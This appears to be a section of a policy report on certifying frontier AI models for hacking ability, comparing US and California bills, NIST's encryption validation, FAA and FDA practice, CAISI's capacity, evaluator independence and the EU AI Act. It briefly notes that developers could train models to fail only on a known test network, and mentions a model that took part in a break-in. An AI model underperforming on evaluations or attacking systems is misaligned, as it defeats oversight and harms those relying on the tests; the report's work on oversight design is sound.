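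The Senate draft that Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September would have combined its blocking power with a "duty of care" for AI companies, according to Stan. Such a duty generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions. It can cover new dangers without a new rule for each, but companies often learn what was reasonable only when a court decides after the harm has happened.

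Maria Cantwell's October framework is another general proposal on catastrophic risk. She is the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and would normally become its chair in January, so her framework may influence the next bill more than the September draft.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, and Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the Obernolte and Trahan version of FRONTIER and argues that it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. This is hard to reconcile with the company's public support for giving the government power to block unsafe models. It also shows that agreeing on such a power in principle settles very little, because the conditions for using it can make it strong or nearly worthless.

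### California's next proposals

California lawmakers may act before Congress does. On December 7 they introduced a package of bills that would temporarily ban work on AI that improves itself, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards, and require emergency plans for shutting down unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The package covers advanced AI in general, but it could still affect AI hacking ability because a safety standard might include a cyber test and a shutdown plan would apply to a model attacking a network.

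A California bill, the Assure Act, would put third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies. It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). SB 53 now requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, so requiring them to admit auditors would be a considerable change. An auditor present while a company trained and tested a model would be much more likely to see an alarming hacking result before launch than one who arrived once a year.

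California's rules could also take effect before federal ones. A state bill that followed SB 53's schedule in 2027, signed in September and effective in January, would apply from January 1, 2028. That is a full year before SAFE AI's main duties would begin if Congress passed it in mid-2027.

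## What would a working certification programme need?

The bills in Congress would leave a regulator to decide most practical questions, such as who runs the tests, who checks the results and what happens when a developer changes its model. The US government has dealt with these questions for three decades in a narrower field, certifying products that encrypt data.

### How NIST certifies encryption

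A cryptographic module is the chip, device or software that encrypts data inside a larger product, such as a phone or storage drive. NIST and Canada's cyber security agency have jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program since 1995. Before that, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), each government office had to assess encryption products itself, without common requirements.

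The program relies on the government's buying power. NIST regards unvalidated encryption as no protection, and a federal agency that has to encrypt sensitive information must use a validated module. Companies may still sell unvalidated modules to the public.

Validation of a cryptographic module starts from a written standard, FIPS 140-3, which has 11 requirement areas and four security levels. A companion document breaks each requirement into statements that must be true of the module. For each statement, it lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the checks the tester must make. A standard for AI hacking ability would need similar detail so that two examiners testing the same model would run the same test.

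The vendor hires a government-accredited private laboratory. If the module fails a requirement, the laboratory tells the vendor, which can fix the module and try again. Once the module passes, the laboratory sends a report to NIST and its Canadian partner. Their reviewers send back questions about the report until they are satisfied.

The certificate lists the exact version and configuration the laboratory tested, and anyone can look it up online. It normally lasts five years. NIST then moves it to a "historical" list, and agencies must decide for themselves whether to keep using the module. If someone finds a flaw, the two governments investigate with the laboratory and can revoke the certificate, attach a warning or take no action. They may also alert the laboratory's accreditor if the testing was poor.

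### Waiting times

The program has often been slow. In a conference presentation, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in the government's part of the process in September 2025 and estimated that about 15 people were handling them. Officials hoped to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026.

Two modules that reached the final stage in mid-2026 had waited months for a review to begin. sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* records at least 341 days on NIST's list, including 250 spent waiting for review. sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE* records 377 days for an Amazon module, including 329 spent waiting.

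By November 24, 2026, that queue had nearly cleared. NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows 182 modules, but only 12 of the named modules were waiting for review. Eight of those had been waiting for less than a month, and the other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025.

Reviews still take months. About 70 modules were under review, and about 70 more were at the stage where laboratories and reviewers exchange comments. That stage can involve further testing, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*. One of the modules at that stage, an encryption library from the company SafeLogic, had been in the process for six months. It entered on May 19, according to Archer (2026) in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*.

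These figures exclude the laboratory's own work. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certification takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000. However, it assumes a queue of almost two years, an assumption that NIST's list no longer supports.

A six-month review would be far too slow for AI models. A developer that released a model every eight weeks, the gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, would release three more during one review. Automation could speed up the process. According to ThreatCluster, NIST has drafted a guide to reviewing test reports automatically because submissions have outpaced its reviewers.

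### When the product changes

NIST has 12 types of submission, depending on what the vendor has changed. A correction to contact details needs only an administrative update. If a change does not affect security, the laboratory confirms this and repeats only the relevant tests. Security changes qualify for a shorter process if they affect less than 30% of the module in each of several categories. For example, changing two of ten security services counts as 20%. A larger change requires full testing as a new module. Fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities have a separate process.

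Counting changed parts would not work for an AI model. A little extra training could raise its hacking ability without changing any part an examiner could identify, and connecting it to a new tool could have a larger effect than retraining it.

A regulator could instead use a short test to decide whether a model needs a full one. Suppose a model has passed a full test with a true success rate of 1% against a simulated network. After each update, the developer runs it against that network 20 times, and a single success triggers a full retest. If the update raised the success rate to 15%, the short test would detect the change 96% of the time. If nothing had changed, it would trigger an unnecessary retest 18% of the time. A typical successful GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so 20 runs at that price would cost about $3,400. The regulator would have to vary the networks, or developers could train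 their models to fail on the one they expected.

### Lessons from aircraft and drugs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each aircraft design and sorts later changes by size. Manufacturers can get minor changes approved by a simpler method, but a substantial redesign needs a new certificate. The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress required the FAA to supervise those employees more closely.

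Drug approval relies more on evidence gathered before sale. A company must show in trials that a drug is safe and effective. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then aims to decide on a standard new-drug application within ten months of accepting it for review. Makers must get approval for major manufacturing changes before selling the altered product, but can report minor ones once a year. The FDA can also approve a dangerous drug on condition that only specially certified doctors prescribe it.

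| Feature | Where it exists | Would it suit a model updated every few weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited private laboratories | Encryption | Yes, if enough qualified evaluators exist |
| Certificate for an exact version | Encryption | Yes, but it should expire in months |
| Different rules for small and large changes | All three | Yes, if measured test results define "large" |
| Fix and retest until the product passes | Encryption | For safeguards; hacking ability is harder to remove |
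| Reviews lasting many months | All three | No |
| Approval for certified users only | Drugs | Yes, for models on the developer's servers |

The fourth feature would be the hardest to copy. A vendor can replace a weak encryption method and leave the rest of its product intact, but trying to remove a model's ability to exploit software could also damage its ability to write and repair software.

### What California has agreed to certify

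California has begun to build one part of such a system. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 sets up a way to approve evaluators and AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register, but neither law certifies models.

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must set out the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use and show that it has qualified staff. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organization, taking into account factors such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. Cybersecurity lapses are important for hacking tests because so many of these tests reached real systems in the summer of 2026.

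SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organizations, and designating an organization does not mean that the state endorses the models it examines. California State Senate material from the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Developers have one incentive to use it. If someone sues over harm from a model, the court may consider an audit that followed the identified standards, although the audit does not decide the case.

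Earlier versions of California's SB 813 went further than the final law. The original would have let private bodies certify AI systems and could have protected the developers of certified models from some liability, according to Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The California State Assembly describes a later version that would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law keeps the approval of evaluators but drops the commission.

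AB 1405 is closer to a license for auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. SB 813 defines such an audit as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a company ran the hacking tests it had promised could count, but running a hacking test would not in itself. The state can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

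In NIST's terms, California will have something like accredited laboratories but no test standard, government review or product certificate. This would be a useful start, because a later federal or state law could require a hacking test from a designated organization without first deciding who was competent. These organizations must also submit annual summaries of their methods, which would give lawmakers several approaches to compare. California officials estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

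### Does the government have the capacity?

CAISI, the federal AI testing body, had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, according to the think tank IFP. IFP puts the full annual cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so that budget could pay for about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

| Budget or proposal | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | About $15 million |
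| AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | $20 million |
| IFP estimate for a limited CAISI | $26 million |
| Administration's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP estimate for a fully equipped CAISI | $84 million |
| Obernolte and Trahan's June draft | $100 million |

The 2027 budget request would also pay for 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), though these are spread across a wider NIST program. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has agreed only that CAISI could use more resources.

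The number of models to test seems manageable. Suppose six developers each released a major model every two months, and testing each one took five people three weeks. The total would be 540 person-weeks a year, or full-time work for about 12 people. The estimate excludes building new simulated networks, which can take months. AISI, the British counterpart to CAISI, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

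CAISI's lack of authority and stability may be a bigger problem than its size. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Axios reported. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but found that CAISI had only a peripheral role in the decisions on Fable and GPT-5.6. Neither the government nor developers have to act on its findings.

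CAISI has had testing agreements with companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May the Commerce Department removed a description of these three agreements from its website without explanation. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports of the ban. The budget request had included $5 million for CAISI to evaluate frontier models and publish the results. CAISI and AISI's joint results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 later became public, so the ban evidently was not absolute or did not last.

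A secret test needs people with security clearances and computers approved for classified work. Public budget figures don't show how much of either the government has for AI testing. The NSA has cleared specialists, but they also have other work. To run the test, the government must either keep a copy of the unreleased model on its own classified machines, which would make it another target for thieves, or send the secret tasks to the developer's servers, which could expose the tasks. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for a rapid expansion of secure computing for sensitive AI work.

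Private evaluators could do much of the unclassified testing, and the security firm Irregular and the nonprofit METR already examine frontier models. But few organizations have shown they can do this work, and developers compete for the same specialists. Illinois will add to the demand when its annual audits start in 2028, though many of the auditors will need compliance experience more than hacking experience.

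### When developers pay their examiners

Encryption vendors pay the laboratories that test their products. A laboratory that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. NIST's system limits this risk through accreditation and government review. SB 813 lets an evaluator charge a developer normal market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a client during an audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterwards.

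These rules would not stop a developer from replacing a strict evaluator with a more lenient one the following year, or end the evaluator's dependence on the developer for access. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR spent them on a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. Free access is reasonable, since an evaluator generally needs to use a company's models to study them. But a company that can withdraw such an expensive resource may have some influence over how far an investigation goes.

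An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared auditors whom factories chose and paid with auditors who were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and checked by other inspectors, who repeated some of their measurements. The second group of auditors was 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

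An AI regulator could collect fees from developers, assign the evaluators itself and repeat some of their tests. If it repeated one test in ten, chosen at random, it would have a 65% chance of rechecking at least one of ten misreported results. Assigning evaluators would be harder than in Gujarat because so few are qualified, and the regulator would have to avoid assigning an evaluator with ties to one developer to that developer's competitors.

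Outside evaluators' access is improving in the meantime. Lau and colleagues report that in September Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and that OpenAI's chief executive said he would match this. Embedded evaluators can see much more than visitors, but they would need a guaranteed right to report unfavourable findings.

### Four designs for a program

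The lightest design is voluntary testing by CAISI. Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball have proposed letting the government "kick the tires" of new models through CAISI and the Cyber Resilience Fund. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed the idea in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* in May, before Trump signed his executive order on testing. A developer with a dangerous model could decline the tests. However, the executive branch has no clear power to make testing compulsory, and voluntary tests would let CAISI find mistakes in its methods before a company's right to sell a product depended on them. The results would be more useful if CAISI could publish at least a summary.

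Independent verification organizations would move most of the testing to private bodies. Fathom, an AI policy group, was the source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have had CAISI license and oversee similar organizations. Evaluators competing for customers might also compete to be lenient, especially if each used its own benchmarks. The regulator could prevent much of this by giving them all the same tests and pass mark, as NIST does for encryption laboratories. That would reduce the variety of methods, one of the attractions of private evaluation, so evaluators should remain free to add their own tests.

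A third approach is to license the users of the strongest cyber tools, an option the Commerce Department described in its 2024 review of open-weight models. A security professional would prove their identity and purpose once, and could then use any participating developer's most capable model. Ordinary customers would get a version with stricter safeguards. Criminals might steal or rent a licensed account, and talented amateurs might fail to qualify. Developers could limit misuse by monitoring licensed accounts and suspending suspicious ones. The regulator could let amateurs qualify with a record of responsibly reported flaws instead of a job at a large company. Licensing would also give rejected defenders somewhere to appeal, which they lack when a developer turns them down privately.

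Staged release would let everyone have the model eventually. OpenAI used an early form of it in 2019, when it released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months while watching for misuse. For models that can hack, the regulator could tie each stage to the repair of software flaws. Selected defenders would first use the model to look for flaws in widely used software, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Access would widen once software makers had fixed most of the serious flaws and customers had had time to install the updates.

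It is hard to decide when enough repairs are complete. The regulator could move to the next stage when the number of serious flaws the model finds each week falls to a low level, or when a deadline passes, rather than require makers to fix 90% of known flaws. That requirement would ignore flaws nobody has found, and one slow software company could hold up the release for everyone. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, offers a reasonable starting point for the deadline. It gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw and generally allows 30 more for users to install the fix before it publishes the details. The 120-day total is about four months, which is also AISI's low estimate of how soon attackers could download a comparable open-weight model.

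### How the European Union does it

The European Union regulates this risk without requiring approval before release. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if the computation used to train it exceeds a threshold one-tenth as high as the one in the American state laws. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. They must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

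The act's preamble mentions "offensive cyber capabilities", and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 makes "cyber offence" one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The code covers models that make sophisticated attacks much easier for people to carry out, so it includes the human-directed attacks that the American state laws mostly leave out. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still follow the act and show some other way that it complies.

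Under the code, the developer does most of the assessment. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception allows for a shortage of experts that an American program would also face. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code.

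If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are requests under the act, but a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than the American state laws allow for a single violation.

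Under the act, developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027, to comply. A developer can therefore launch a model with severe hacking ability in Europe without a certificate, but the Commission has the legal power to restrict or recall it afterwards.
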